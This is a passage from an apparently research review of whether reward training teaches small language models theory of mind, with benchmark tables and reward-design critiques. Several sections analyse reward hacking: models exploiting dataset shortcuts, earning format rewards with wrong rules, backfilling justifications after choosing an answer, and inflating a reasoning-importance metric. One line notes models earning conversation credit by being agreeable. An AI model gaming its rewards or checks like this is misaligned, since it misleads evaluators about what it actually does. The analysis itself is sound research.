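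Removing the answer options also changes the scoring, which could affect the results. Instead of checking a letter, a program has to recognise the right container in the model's own words, and a lenient program might accept an answer that names two containers. Gong and colleagues chose Hi-ToM to limit this problem, since each answer is a name that appears in the story. Scoring is also unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the change would have to raise Qwen3-8B's score with thinking on and lower it with thinking off.

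The 2,048-token output limit could explain that difference, as it could some of the harm from long reasoning. A model that goes back and forth between 15 options may reach the limit before it answers, while a model with thinking off writes much less and would rarely reach it. If every response finished once the options were removed, the gains could be explained by only about 21% of DeepSeek-R1's responses and 24% of Qwen3-8B's having been cut off before.

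Think-to-Match did not help on ToMATO or ToMBench, where questions about feelings and intentions can have many reasonable answers. In one ToMBench question, a girl smiles at her friend while they watch other children play. Reasoning without the options, the model answered that the smile might mean they had agreed to go to the park, which was not one of the four choices. On questions like this, the options indicate what kind of answer is expected, so removing them takes away a distraction but also makes the question harder.

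## Transfer to deeper questions, new formats and less templated stories

A model that has learned to track beliefs should also track them in stories and questions unlike the ones it trained on. *Can Small LLMs Learn a Robust Theory of Mind via RLVR?* (Sarangi and Salam, 2026) reports the broadest test of whether reward training (RLVR) teaches models to do this, and concludes that it does not in small models.

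The paper is a revision of their 2025 preprint. The preprint's title stated that small models do not learn a generalizable theory of mind. The new title is a question, and its subtitle limits the study to the false-belief task. The new abstract omits the claim that long training leads models to "hack" statistical patterns in the datasets. It adds that scores on unfamiliar benchmarks sometimes rise, but at unpredictable points in training, and that these gains don't extend to other unfamiliar benchmarks. The main conclusion is the same. The figures below come from the preprint.

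### Seven training mixes

Sarangi and Salam took 900 training questions each from Hi-ToM, FANToM and ExploreToM and trained seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models on each dataset alone, each pair, and all three together. They used REINFORCE++, which compares each response with the average for the whole batch, instead of GRPO. They trained for ten passes through the data and kept the version that did best on a separate validation set.

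They then tested all seven models on 12 tasks, some from the training datasets and others new to every model. The new tasks were questions from OpenToM, fourth-order questions from Hi-ToM, and FANToM questions that ask for a list of characters.

| Trained on | ExploreToM | FANToM, yes/no | Hi-ToM | OpenToM | FANToM, lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, direct answer | 60.5% | 20.5% | 40.6% | 55.3% | 29.6% |
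| Nothing, step-by-step prompt | 57.5% | 27.0% | 44.4% | 59.2% | 43.0% |
| Hi-ToM | 56.9% | 18.5% | 82.9% | 59.9% | 45.8% |
| FANToM | 54.4% | 91.5% | 41.7% | 59.9% | 40.9% |
| ExploreToM | 85.1% | 14.5% | 37.1% | 60.0% | 43.2% |
| Hi-ToM and FANToM | 59.5% | 93.0% | 71.7% | 61.8% | 44.0% |
| Hi-ToM and ExploreToM | 83.2% | 24.0% | 81.2% | 61.2% | 45.9% |
| FANToM and ExploreToM | 79.0% | 91.0% | 42.5% | 56.9% | 43.6% |
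| All three | 81.1% | 92.0% | 81.2% | 59.4% | 41.8% |

Every model did well on the datasets it had trained on and gained little or nothing elsewhere. On OpenToM, the seven trained models scored between 56.9% and 61.8%, while the untrained model scored 59.2% when prompted to reason step by step. The model trained on all three datasets scored 59.4%, so training on more datasets did not help.

The gap is widest on second-order questions. The model trained only on Hi-ToM answered 77.5% of Hi-ToM's second-order questions correctly, up from 48.3%. On OpenToM's second-order questions about an object's location, it scored 42%, slightly below the untrained model's 44%. A model of this size can learn to answer such questions. Zhong and colleagues' 7B model scored 85% on similar ones after training on OpenToM itself.

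### Yes/no questions and lists of characters

FANToM allows a tighter comparison because the conversations stay the same and only the form of the answer changes. All four models trained on FANToM scored above 90% on its yes/no questions. On questions about which characters know something, they scored between 40.9% and 44.0%, about the same as the untrained model's 43.0%. Sarangi and Salam conclude that the models had learned a fixed way of answering one type of question and had not formed a representation of each character's knowledge that they could use to answer others.

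A list is harder to get right than a yes-or-no answer because one wrong name can make the whole list wrong. A model that judged each person correctly 91.5% of the time, independently of the others, would get about 70% of four-person lists completely right. So strict scoring could explain a sizeable drop, but not a drop to the low forties.

The untrained model got 27% of the yes/no questions right, below the 50% expected from guessing, but it got 43% of the lists right. With only 27% accuracy on each person, it would almost never have produced a correct list of four. It evidently tracked who had heard what better than its yes/no answers suggest, and probably gave one of the two answers too often. Reversing every yes/no answer would have raised its score to 73%, so much of the 65-point gain from training may have come from correcting this bias.

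Training on ExploreToM seems to have strengthened the model's habit of answering "yes", since its yes/no score on FANToM fell to 14.5%. The correct answer to most of ExploreToM's yes/no questions is "yes". If the FANToM questions were mostly about people who had missed something, the correct answer would usually be "no", and the habit would produce this low score. Reporting accuracy separately for questions with the answer "yes" and those with the answer "no" would show whether this explanation is right.

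The steady average on list questions also combines a gain on one type with a loss on the other. Across the four models trained on FANToM, average accuracy rose from 38% to 45% on questions that ask who knows a piece of information, and fell from 48% to 40% on questions that ask who could answer a question. Both types depend on who was present when the subject came up, so a model that had learned to track this should have improved on both.

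### Accuracy by order

Before training, the model did worse on Hi-ToM's deeper questions. Sarangi and Salam then trained separate versions of it on questions of different orders, with 900 questions for each.

| Trained on | First order | Second order | Third order | Fourth order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 65.8% | 48.3% | 29.2% | 34.2% |
| First order | 75.0% | 56.7% | 38.3% | 27.5% |
| Second order | 41.7% | 67.5% | 76.7% | 70.8% |
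| Third order | 43.3% | 59.2% | 70.0% | 72.5% |
| Fourth order | 35.0% | 52.5% | 73.3% | 85.8% |
| First and second | 75.8% | 75.8% | 68.9% | 62.5% |
| First to third | 73.3% | 77.5% | 86.7% | 94.2% |
| First to fourth | 63.3% | 71.7% | 85.8% | 94.2% |

The model trained on orders one to three scored highest on fourth-order questions, which it was not trained on. Accuracy also rose with order for the three mixes that combined Hi-ToM with other datasets, so the pattern was not specific to one training run. Sarangi and Salam consider this their most compelling evidence of "hacking", because each extra level of belief should make a question harder.

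That expectation holds for nested simulation but not for the last-jointly-witnessed rule, so a rising curve could come from valid belief tracking. The model trained on orders one to three also improved on first-order questions, from 65.8% to 73.3%, so its high fourth-order score did not come with a loss of first-order accuracy.

First-order accuracy fell to 35.0% in the model trained only on fourth-order questions, and training only on second- or third-order questions caused a similar drop. A model that had learned the last-jointly-witnessed rule in general form should not get worse at first-order questions, because for one character the rule just gives the place where that character last saw the object.

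The outermost-character rule from the dataset audit doesn't explain the drop either, because it is normally right on first-order questions. The cruder rule of naming the object's location when the first person leaves fits much better. In the simple one-round stories used earlier to calculate how often these rules work, it gives the following scores:

| | First order | Second order | Third order | Fourth order |
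|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location when the first person leaves | 39–60% | 61–70% | 78–80% | 90% |
| Model trained on fourth order only | 35.0% | 52.5% | 73.3% | 85.8% |
| Correct tracking on half the questions, the crude rule on the rest | 69–80% | 81–85% | 89–90% | 95% |
| Model trained on orders one to three | 73.3% | 77.5% | 86.7% | 94.2% |

The model trained on fourth-order questions scored below the crude rule's range at every order, by four to nine points. It may have learned that the answer is usually an early location and stopped using the character names in the question.

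The model trained on orders one to three did too well on first-order questions to have relied on the crude rule alone. But its scores are within four points of what a half-and-half mixture would produce at the low end of the range. A model could therefore do better on deeper questions without tracking beliefs more reliably, because its guesses are right more often there.

This match is suggestive at best. The calculation leaves out Hi-ToM's claims and its stories with several rounds, and other mixtures could produce similar curves. The model trained only on first-order questions shows how unreliable it is to infer a strategy from scores. It scored 75%, 57%, 38% and 28% on first- to fourth-order questions, which is close to what two different strategies would produce. Nested simulation that got each level right 75% of the time would score 75%, 56%, 42% and 32%, and treating every question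 as a first-order question about one of the names would score about 75%, 49%, 38% and 32%.

A better test would use fourth-order questions that don't mention the first person to leave, with stories in which the object moves after that person leaves but before the second person does. The crude rule gets all of these questions wrong, while the last-jointly-witnessed rule gets them right. The test needs no new training, only a breakdown of answers the existing models have already given.

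Lu and colleagues present fourth-order success as generalization because their models also trained only on lower orders. But the fourth-order questions came from the same script as most of the training questions. Four of their five reward-trained models scored higher on fourth-order questions than on Hi-ToM as a whole, and so did all five models trained on answers alone. GPT-4o, which had no such training, scored 46% on fourth-order questions and 69% overall. Training on these stories, by either method, seems to raise fourth-order scores above overall scores.

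### The same plots in natural prose

Lu and colleagues' other results are more favourable. They tested their models on ToMi, which none had trained on, and on ExploreToM stories rewritten as natural prose. The training data included ExploreToM stories only in raw form. The table shows accuracy before and after reward training.

| Model | ToMi | ExploreToM, raw | ExploreToM, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
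| 0.5B | 29.4% → 54.3% | 60.5% → 93.3% | 55.0% → 72.6% |
| 1.5B | 54.1% → 75.9% | 54.8% → 90.1% | 43.5% → 70.7% |
| 3B | 47.8% → 80.2% | 47.4% → 93.4% | 49.8% → 78.1% |
| 7B | 54.7% → 74.0% | 59.4% → 91.7% | 45.4% → 74.8% |
| 7B-1M | 54.9% → 81.1% | 37.3% → 92.3% | 41.5% → 77.2% |
| GPT-4o, no extra training | 62.0% | 67.4% | 62.5% |

Four of the five trained models beat GPT-4o on ToMi, and all five beat it on the rewritten stories, where they kept between 54% and 91% of the gain they had made on the raw ones. So the models did not simply memorise the wording of the script.

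They did depend on it to some extent, because their scores were 15 to 21 points lower on rewritten stories than on raw ones, while GPT-4o's was only five points lower. Supervised fine-tuning on bare answers gave similar results, with scores of 70% to 78% on the rewritten stories, so the transfer did not depend on written reasoning. Written reasoning may have hurt the smallest model on ToMi, where the 0.5B model scored 78% after supervised fine-tuning and 54% after reward training.

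Some of the drop may come from the rewriting itself. In one raw story, Lucas secretly watches Brody move a typewriter into a cardboard box. In the rewritten version, the typewriter "glided off its perch" into the box as Lucas watches. The rewrite omits who moved it and that Lucas was hiding, so a question about what Brody thinks Lucas knows would no longer have a clear answer.

Naturally worded stories can still have predictable plots. In both versions, the rule "name the last container" correctly predicts where Evelyn, who moved the typewriter last, will look for it. Lu and colleagues warn that richer prose may not stop such strategies from working if the underlying logic stays predictable.

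The same caution applies, in varying degrees, to the datasets that language models wrote from the start. OpenToM's narratives are long and varied, but most share one plot, in which two characters know where an object is and one of them moves it. ToMATO's conversations don't follow such a plot, but they come from two models playing assigned roles. A high score on either dataset shows more than one on Hi-ToM, but it doesn't show how a model would handle a situation not designed as a test.

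### Training on OpenToM

Zhong and colleagues found more transfer than Sarangi and Salam did. They started from the same 7B model but trained it on datasets that had passed their shortcut audit. In one experiment, they trained the model only on first-order questions and tested it on second-order ones.

| Training | OpenToM, second order | ToMATO, second order |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7% | 62.2% |
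| Supervised, first order only | 65.3% | 81.7% |
| Reward with reasoning, first order only | 74.3% | 84.8% |

After reward training on both first- and second-order questions, the model scored 87.7% on OpenToM's second-order questions. Training on first-order questions alone achieved about two thirds of that gain. It was weakest on exact locations, where the model scored 59%, compared with 85% after training on both orders. On ToMATO, reward training's three-point lead over supervised fine-tuning came mostly from questions about knowledge, and the two methods tied on desire and emotion.

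The weakness of this experiment is that a model can answer some second-order questions correctly by treating them as first-order. If Joseph sees Sergio move a banana, "Where does Sergio think it is?" and "Where does Joseph think Sergio thinks it is?" have the same answer. Zhong and colleagues found that their model often confused the two orders when it made mistakes. Scoring only the second-order questions whose answer differs from the first-order one would measure how much the model had learned about nested beliefs.

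New settings hurt the reward-trained model less than the supervised one on MMToM, which includes video, as they did in the rewrites of OpenToM for hospitals, museums and airports. Zhong and colleagues trained the models on scenes in apartments and tested them in five computer-generated settings, including ancient Egypt and outer space. Average accuracy fell by 2.4 points for the reward-trained model (from 83.3% to 80.9%) and by 7.3 points for the supervised one (from 74.3% to 67.0%).

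Their last set of experiments moved between datasets. These are the results for the 7B model:

| Trained on | Tested on | Untrained | Supervised | Reward with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenToM | ToMATO | 67.5% | 56.8% | 70.4% |
| OpenToM | ExploreToM | 62.0% | 63.5% | 71.0% |
| ExploreToM | Hi-ToM | 43.6% | 34.2% | 35.3% |

Reward training on OpenToM raised accuracy on both of the other datasets, while supervised fine-tuning lowered accuracy on ToMATO by more than ten points. The change in format could explain part of that loss, since a model that learns to give bare answers to OpenToM's questions may struggle with ToMATO's four lettered options. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that the datasets differ in their templates and labels, so the scores do not measure only the transfer of theory of mind.

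The nine-point gain on ExploreToM is harder to interpret than the 2.9-point gain on ToMATO, because ExploreToM failed the shortcut audit. A model could gain nine points there just by naming a container from the end of the story more often. ToMATO passed the audit, so the gain on it is better evidence of belief tracking, but it is small compared with the 22.5 points gained by training on ToMATO itself.

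### How far the training data explain the disagreement

Sarangi and Salam's models did well on the datasets they were trained on and poorly elsewhere. This is what we would expect if those datasets reward a rule that works only on their own stories, and all three later failed Zhong and colleagues' audit.

The two groups' results also agree where their experiments overlap. Training on ExploreToM cut accuracy on Hi-ToM by 8.3 points in Zhong and colleagues' study and by 7.3 points in Sarangi and Salam's, measured against the step-by-step prompt. In the first study, it made no difference whether the training used rewards or answers alone, and a 3B model also lost accuracy. Similar losses in two separate studies suggest that the data matter more than the algorithm.

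Training data do not fully explain why the two papers reach different conclusions, partly because their results differ less than those conclusions imply. Sarangi and Salam's best mix of training data raised accuracy on OpenToM by 2.6 points, which they describe as no significant improvement. Zhong and colleagues found a gain of 2.9 points on ToMATO, which they describe as successful transfer. The ToMATO result is somewhat stronger because it is an average of three runs, while the OpenToM result is the best of seven models, whose average gain was 0.7 points. Still, if scores on unfamiliar benchmarks rise and fall unpredictably during training, as Sarangi and Salam now report, a gain of two or three points may depend on when training stops.

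Prompts can have effects of this size too. Asking Sarangi and Salam's untrained model to reason step by step raised its score by 3.9 points on OpenToM and by 13.4 points on the FANToM lists. A trained model that reasons before it answers should be compared with an untrained one that does the same.

Zhong and colleagues also trained differently, with a learning rate 40 times as high, about three times as many questions, and two passes through the data instead of ten. They compared ExploreToM with OpenToM under their own fixed settings, but never tested the two models on the same unfamiliar dataset. The model trained on ExploreToM lost accuracy on Hi-ToM, which has 15 answer options and questions up to fourth order, while the model trained on OpenToM gained accuracy on datasets with questions no deeper than second order. Testing both models on ToMATO and Hi-ToM would separate the effect of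 the training data from the difficulty of the test.

### Stories by people and live conversation

No published study appears to have used reinforcement learning to train a model on false-belief stories and then tested it on stories written by people or in conversation with a person. Lu and colleagues list naturalistic and human-annotated scenarios as future work. Zhong and colleagues note that they tested only synthetic questions and answers, and that theory of mind may need to be judged by how a model acts. For each of four benchmarks, Oh and colleagues trained and tested on separate questions from the same benchmark, and they say their results may not carry over to more natural settings.

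Some researchers have used rewards to train models directly in conversation. *One Model, All Roles* (2026) starts from the same seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and has it play every part in conversations from SOTOPIA, a set of role-playing tasks in which each character has a private goal. OpenAI's GPT-5 scores each participant on seven criteria, including whether it achieved its goal, kept its secrets and preserved the relationship. *Enhancing Social Intelligence in LLMs with Hierarchical Reasoning and Utterance-Level Goal Rewarding* (2026) also uses SOTOPIA, with GPT-4o as the conversation partner in its main experiments. *ToMAS* (2026) builds test questions and rewards from cases in which groups of AI agents failed at a task because one misjudged what information another had. Its training experiment is only exploratory.

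These projects show that live interaction can supply a reward, but they can't show what a model learns from false-belief stories, because none of them trained a model on such stories. Their conversation partners are language models, not people. *ZenGen* (2026) also points out that a model can earn credit in a conversation by being agreeable or cautious, without understanding who knows what.

The missing experiment would not be difficult. Researchers could ask an existing model trained on OpenToM and its untrained counterpart questions about short stories written by people who had never seen a false-belief test. If the trained model still did better, its skill would have transferred to stories without a template. The main difficulty would be checking the answers, since ordinary stories often don't make clear what a character noticed.

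### How current models do on newer tests

The strongest general-purpose models still have room to improve on benchmarks from 2026. *ZenGen* introduced SoMBench, which has 3,481 expert-checked questions about 284 social situations and covers conflicts, deception and social norms as well as mental states. In July 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 came first of 20 models with 72.1%, ahead of GPT-5.4 with 69.4%. Qwen3-8B came last with 42.7%. No model reached 90% in any of the benchmark's 17 areas, whereas the best models had passed that mark on 40% of the reported measures for Hi-ToM and a third of those for FANToM.

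Question format has a large effect in SoMBench, much as it does in FANToM. Average accuracy was 94.5% on questions with one correct option and 55.6% on those with several. *ZenGen* attributes the gap to a failure to keep track of several compatible facts about a situation. But a model that judged each of four options correctly 86% of the time would get all four right only about 55% of the time. The averages are also doubtful, because weighting them by the number of questions in each format gives an overall average of 69%, while the averages for short and long stories are both about 59%.

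*Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) replaced questions about a story with a game in which two copies of the same model must choose the same word from a list of four without communicating. No word is correct in itself, so each copy has to look for a Schelling point, the word that each expects the other to expect.

In one game, the first player is a tailor, the second is a surgeon, and the words are "bicycle", "scalpel", "fabric" and "stitches". The best choice depends on what the players know about each other:

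| What the players know | Expected choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Each knows the other's profession | stitches | It relates to both professions |
| Only the tailor knows the other's profession | scalpel | The surgeon has no reason to think of fabric, and the tailor knows this |
| Neither knows the other's profession | bicycle | It favours neither profession |

Each player also knows what the other knows, so the tailor's choice in the second case resembles a false-belief question. He has to set aside something he knows and reason from the surgeon's more limited view.

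The researchers tested 14 models, each on ten pairs of professions with three different prompts. Gemini 3.1 Pro made the expected choice almost every time in the first two cases. When neither player knew the other's profession, it did poorly unless the prompt told it to think about the other player's knowledge. Without that prompt, most of the other models agreed on the expected word in 20% to 30% of games when one player knew more, and almost never when neither knew the other's profession. Two players choosing at random would agree on the expected word about 6% of the time.

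Rocca and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro classify the mistakes in the losing games. When only one player knew the other's profession, the most common mistake was misjudging or ignoring what the other player knew. In many other games, both players correctly described who knew what but still chose different words. So a model can track knowledge well enough to answer a question about it and still fail to act on it.

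The game has its own weaknesses. It uses only ten pairs of professions, so a result of 20% to 30% means two or three games for each prompt. The researchers chose the correct word in advance and counted a match on any other word as accidental, although the players were told only to match. They have not yet tried the game on people, so nobody knows how many would choose "bicycle". Each model plays with a copy of itself, so two players may agree only because they have the same tendencies.

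Rocca and colleagues doubt that training on written false-belief stories would help models with this kind of task, and recommend training them in games that require taking another player's view. Their experiment does not test whether training on stories helps. The 14 models included the seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, but only in its general-purpose form. Having the versions that Zhong and colleagues trained on OpenToM play the same 90 games would test this directly.

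## Training changes meant to reward belief tracking

When a model trains on stories without known shortcuts, the reward still depends only on the answer and its format. Several groups have changed the reward itself, or the kind of reasoning a model must write to be rewarded. Most report higher scores, though the gains often have other possible causes.

### Writing an if-then rule

Oh and colleagues noted that a model may correctly say what a character believes and still predict the wrong action. In one of their stories, Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk for a customer's latte, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk while she is busy. The correct prediction is that Noor will make the latte, because she thinks the pitcher still holds oat milk. To link perception, belief and action, the team trained models to write a one-sentence if-then rule before each answer.

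A response gains 0.5 points for the right format and loses 0.5 otherwise. It also gains 2 points for a correct answer or loses 2 for a wrong one. The format check requires a rule that contains the word "if" followed by some text. Nothing else about the rule affects the score, so a response with the rule that attributed an engineer's belief about her code to the donuts she noticed would earn the full 2.5 points if its answer was correct.

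The table gives average accuracy for five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters.

| Training | Hi-ToM | ToMi | BigToM | OpenToM | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, answer only | 32.0% | 74.0% | 82.5% | 78.1% | 66.7% |
| Supervised, rule then answer | 31.3% | 60.6% | 84.0% | 69.6% | 61.4% |
| Reward, free reasoning | 35.3% | 71.4% | 87.2% | 74.1% | 67.0% |
| Reward, rule then answer | 47.0% | 82.6% | 91.2% | 76.3% | 74.2% |

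The rule method scored about seven points higher than free reasoning and used about half as many tokens (25.2 versus 52.1). It also scored highest with three Llama models, except with the smallest one on OpenToM.

The gain was over 11 points on Hi-ToM and ToMi, which failed the shortcut audit, and only two on OpenToM, which passed it. ToMi's known shortcuts cover only its control questions, so they don't explain the whole gain there. Scores on BigToM, chosen partly to test the link from belief to action, rose by four points. Most of that gain came from the 0.5B model, and the other four models gained about two points on average.

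Shorter reasoning might have helped by itself, so Oh and colleagues also trained models to keep their free reasoning to about one sentence. An appendix adds a second control. Before reward training, the rule-writing models had a short supervised warm-up on 55 to 80 rules per dataset, all written by OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. The paper describes no such warm-up for free reasoning. These are the averages on Hi-ToM from a single run of each kind:

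| Reward training | Accuracy on Hi-ToM |
|---|---|
| Free reasoning | 35.7% |
| Free reasoning, about one sentence | 37.4% |
| Rule, no warm-up | 38.5% |
| Rule, with warm-up | 47.2% |

As Oh and colleagues conclude, brevity explains little of the gain. The rule format also explains little of it, since rules without the warm-up scored only one point higher than short free reasoning. Across all four datasets, rules without the warm-up beat ordinary free reasoning by 0.84 points, and the warm-up added 5.95 more. Giving the free-reasoning models a similar warm-up, with short explanations written by GPT-5-mini, would show whether rules have any advantage of their own.

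Training on a few dozen example rules helped when reward training followed, but supervised fine-tuning on rules alone lowered average accuracy from 66.7% to 61.4%. Oh and colleagues suggest that the models learned to produce rules at the expense of the answer. That seems plausible, because supervised fine-tuning trains the model on every token, and a rule has many more tokens than an answer.

Some of the example rules may also have been wrong. GPT-5-mini wrote them without seeing the stored answers, and the team kept a rule if GPT-5-mini then answered the question correctly with it. A model can answer correctly despite a bad rule, so this filter has the same weakness as the reward. In one printed example, Benjamin sees Charlotte move some corn from a chest to a crate after Jackson has left. Jackson should expect Benjamin to think the corn is still in the chest. Under GPT-5-mini's rule, Jackson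 would expect Benjamin to think it is in the crate, where Benjamin saw Charlotte put it.

Oh and colleagues acknowledge that their reward doesn't depend on whether a rule is correct or whether the model uses it. They add that the gains may come from concise reasoning or a fixed template. The method clearly raises scores, but the evidence that it teaches belief tracking is weak.

### Naming whose belief is in question

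Zhong and colleagues designed an extra reward to prevent their model's most common mistake, losing track of the relevant character or object. At each level of a nested question, the model must name the character who holds the belief and who or what that belief is about. For "Where does Ben think Ana thinks the ball is?", the pairs would be Ben and Ana, then Ana and the ball.

The total reward has three parts, each worth one point: the format, the answer and the pairs. The model earns the point for pairs only if every pair is right, because confusing one level can make the whole chain wrong.

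| Training | OpenToM | ToMATO |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, ordinary reward | 89.14% | 90.00% |
| GRPO, extra reward for the pairs | 90.56% | 91.92% |
| DAPO, ordinary reward | 90.84% | 91.12% |

The extra reward added 1.4 points on OpenToM and 1.9 on ToMATO. Switching to DAPO, a variant of GRPO, without changing the reward helped slightly more on OpenToM. The new reward was meant to stop the model from treating second-order questions as first-order ones, but Zhong and colleagues report only overall accuracy for it, so it isn't clear whether it worked.

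The pairs also come from the question, not from the story. A model could name Ben and Ana correctly and still answer "drawer" when the right answer is "bag". That response would earn two points, the same as one with the right answer and the wrong pairs. So the reward encourages careful reading of the question, which belief tracking requires, but it doesn't check whether the model tracked who saw what.

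### Shuffled videos

Another idea is to reward a model for relying on the order of events. In *Reality vs Counterfactual*, Hou, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that accepts video. The training clips last 30 seconds and come from cameras that people wore, and the questions ask about the wearer's goal, belief or next action. The method has three steps:

1. The model answers a question several times after seeing the clip in its real order. Call the share of correct answers p.
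2. It answers again after seeing the same clip with its frames shuffled, which serves as the "counterfactual" version. Call this share q.
3. If p > 0.8q, every correct answer from step 1 earns a bonus of 0.3.

The 0.6 threshold is lenient. A model that is right 75% of the time on both versions still gets the bonus.

The bonus may also have little effect. Within a group, either all the correct responses receive it or none do, and widening the reward gap between right and wrong answers doesn't change GRPO's advantages. Under the paper's equations, the bonus matters only when responses also differ in format or in a separate bonus for length. The plain GRPO model used for comparison had no length bonus, so the length bonus could explain some of the difference between the two models.

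| Test | Before training | Plain GRPO | With the contrast bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset, 150 questions | 54.7% | 82.7% | 84.7% |
| Different dataset, 120 questions | 51.7% | 52.5% | 57.5% |

Almost all the improvement on the first test came from ordinary reward training. The contrast bonus added three correct answers there and six on the second test, only one of them to a question about beliefs. Hou and colleagues used a single random seed, and two of the five settings they tried for the bonus did worse than plain GRPO.

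They conclude from a comparison of sample traces that their model uses the order of events, while the model trained with plain GRPO relies on isolated actions. Testing both models on shuffled clips would check this more directly, since a model that relies on order should do much worse on them.

Even a large drop would not show that the model tracks beliefs, because the camera shows roughly what its wearer sees, so the model seldom has to set aside something the wearer doesn't know. For false-belief stories, it would be more useful to compare two versions that differ only in whether a character saw the object move.

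### Checking beliefs line by line

None of these three methods checks what a model writes about a character's belief. Such a check is possible with scripted stories, because a script that tracks who is in the room can determine what the character believes after every line.

*DEL-ToM* uses such labels, though not as a training reward. GPT-4o-mini reasoned line by line through 20,000 generated Hi-ToM-style examples, and a simulator built on dynamic epistemic logic marked each step right or wrong. An eight-billion-parameter Llama model learned to predict these marks. That model then scores up to 1,024 reasoning traces per question from a smaller model, and the method selects the answer with the highest total score.

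| Model | Hi-ToM, one trace | Hi-ToM, with checker | Hand-written stories, one trace | Hand-written stories, with checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 75.1% | 84.5% | 84.4% | 89.4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 55.5% | 64.5% | 18.1% | 40.6% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 44.3% | 60.0% | 21.0% | 27.5% |

Choosing the most common answer did not raise accuracy, so extra attempts alone don't explain the checker's benefit. The checker also helped on Kosinski's hand-written stories, which include versions where the character's belief is true, so a simple preference for outdated locations is an unlikely explanation. However, the small models themselves don't change. The scores measure their performance combined with that of a larger model that has learned to recognise good answers.

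A checker also enforces whatever conventions its authors chose. In *DEL-ToM*'s example trace, Chloe moves some celery to a green bucket and leaves. Liam moves it to a red bathtub, leaves later, and then announces to everyone that it is in a white bathtub. The question is where Owen thinks Liam thinks Chloe thinks the celery is. The answer in the trace remains "green bucket" because of a rule that public claims affect only first- and second-order beliefs. But under Hi-ToM's assumptions, Chloe trusts Liam because he left after her, and Owen heard the claim too, so "white bathtub" seems the better answer. A reward based on these labels would penalise a model for giving it.

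No published study appears to have used line-by-line belief labels as a reward for training on false-belief stories. The closest work concerns a model's beliefs about hidden objects, not about other minds. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (Sin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) includes a task in which a model lifts cups to find a red cylinder. After two lifts, the cylinder could be under cup 2 or cup 4. The simulator computes which answers are still consistent with the evidence and rewards the next action accordingly. Lifting another cup scores close to zero, while naming cup 4 scores about −7, even if the cylinder is there.

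This reward raised accuracy for all three models on all three benchmarks. Before training, the models wrote that several answers were still possible and then gave one anyway on 3% to 68% of the turns where this could happen. After training, they did so on 0.1% to 2.2%. But their stated beliefs were not consistently more accurate, and neither were their answers when they had the same amount of evidence. The models had mainly learned to act on their beliefs, which is close to what Oh and colleagues set out to achieve.

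Sin and colleagues object to a different design, used in *Agent-BRACE* (2026), in which a language model compares an agent's stated beliefs with the true state of the environment. Under this design, a lucky guess of "cup 4" would score better than the justified belief "cup 2 or cup 4". A checker for false-belief stories likewise has to judge beliefs by the evidence each character had, rather than by the true state.

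### The cost without a script

For ordinary stories, people or other models have to supply the correct beliefs, which can take a lot of work. *MindPower* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) used 590 simulated household scenes that each took 25 to 70 minutes to record, or at least 245 hours in total. Five trained annotators then labelled what a robot assistant should perceive, believe, want, intend, decide and do in each scene.

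During training, a language model converts both the labels and the output of the model being trained into short standard phrases, and the reward measures how much the two sets of phrases overlap. A wrong location therefore counts as only one mismatched phrase among many, although the location alone may determine whether a belief is true or false.

*Social-R1* (Wu, Lei and colleagues, 2026) used language models to do most of the checking. The training set was 700 difficult questions annotated by experts. GPT-4o judged whether the reasoning moved in order from social cues to mental states, goals and a response, and a smaller model scored the content of each stage. Their four-billion-parameter model beat a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on all eight of their benchmarks.

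The content scorer is much less reliable than a script. When picking the better of two pieces of reasoning, it agreed with human experts 87.5% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. Wu and colleagues want to stop "answer-driven backfilling", in which a model picks an answer first and then builds a justification for it. But the scorer learned from reference explanations that OpenAI's o3 wrote after being given the correct answer, so it may have learned what a good justification looks like, whether or not the reasoning came before the answer.

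### Could a model pass the check without using its beliefs?

A model that backfills can pass even an exact line-by-line check. In the celery story, the correct entry changes from "red envelope" to "green bucket" when Chloe moves the celery, and then stays the same. A model that has already guessed "green bucket" could copy the celery's true location until the celery reaches the green bucket, then repeat "green bucket" to the end. All 16 entries would match the labels, even though the model never tracked who was in the room.

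The same trick works in any one-round story without claims, as long as the object never returns to a container it has left. The nested belief follows the true location until one of the named characters leaves, and then it stops changing. Checking one nested belief after every line therefore adds nothing here to checking the answer. It would be better to have the model state who witnessed each move, or give several characters' beliefs at once, because it could guess one belief correctly without knowing the others.

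*AVCORP* (2026) found a related problem in a game where models try to identify deceivers. It rewarded models for filling in structured statements about the other players. Four of the five original rewards stopped distinguishing between responses because scores had reached the maximum, and two could be maximised without identifying the deceivers. The revised version replaced those two with rewards that compare the model's suspicions with the players' actual roles.

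Correct beliefs for several characters, on stories built to defeat shortcuts, would be good evidence that a model can track beliefs. They still wouldn't show that its answer depends on them. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measure this dependence by cutting a trace after each token and making the model answer:

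CIR = (1/T) Σₖ JS(pₖ, p_T)

CIR stands for "causal importance of reasoning", and T is the number of tokens in the trace. pₖ is the probability of the model's original answer after the first k tokens, p_T is its probability after the full trace, and JS measures how far apart the two are. If the probability is already close to p_T before the trace begins and stays there, CIR is close to zero.

The researchers trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 with ordinary rewards on 40 reasoning tasks, none of them about theory of mind. CIR fell on 19 of the tasks. A second measure, of whether another model reaches the same answer from the trace alone as from the trace and the question together, fell on 17.

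Adding either measure to the reward generally raised both measures and left accuracy about the same. On eight tasks with very low scores, a supervised warm-up on 64 explanations by o3-mini raised the CIR measured after reward training from about 0.05 to 0.4, and accuracy also rose. Oh and colleagues used a warm-up of about the same size, so it may have made their models rely more on their rules, but they did not measure this.

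A model rewarded for CIR can also raise it by answering badly whenever its trace is cut short. Yu and colleagues found that their models wrote more useful intermediate steps, which suggests that the reward did not mainly teach them to do this.

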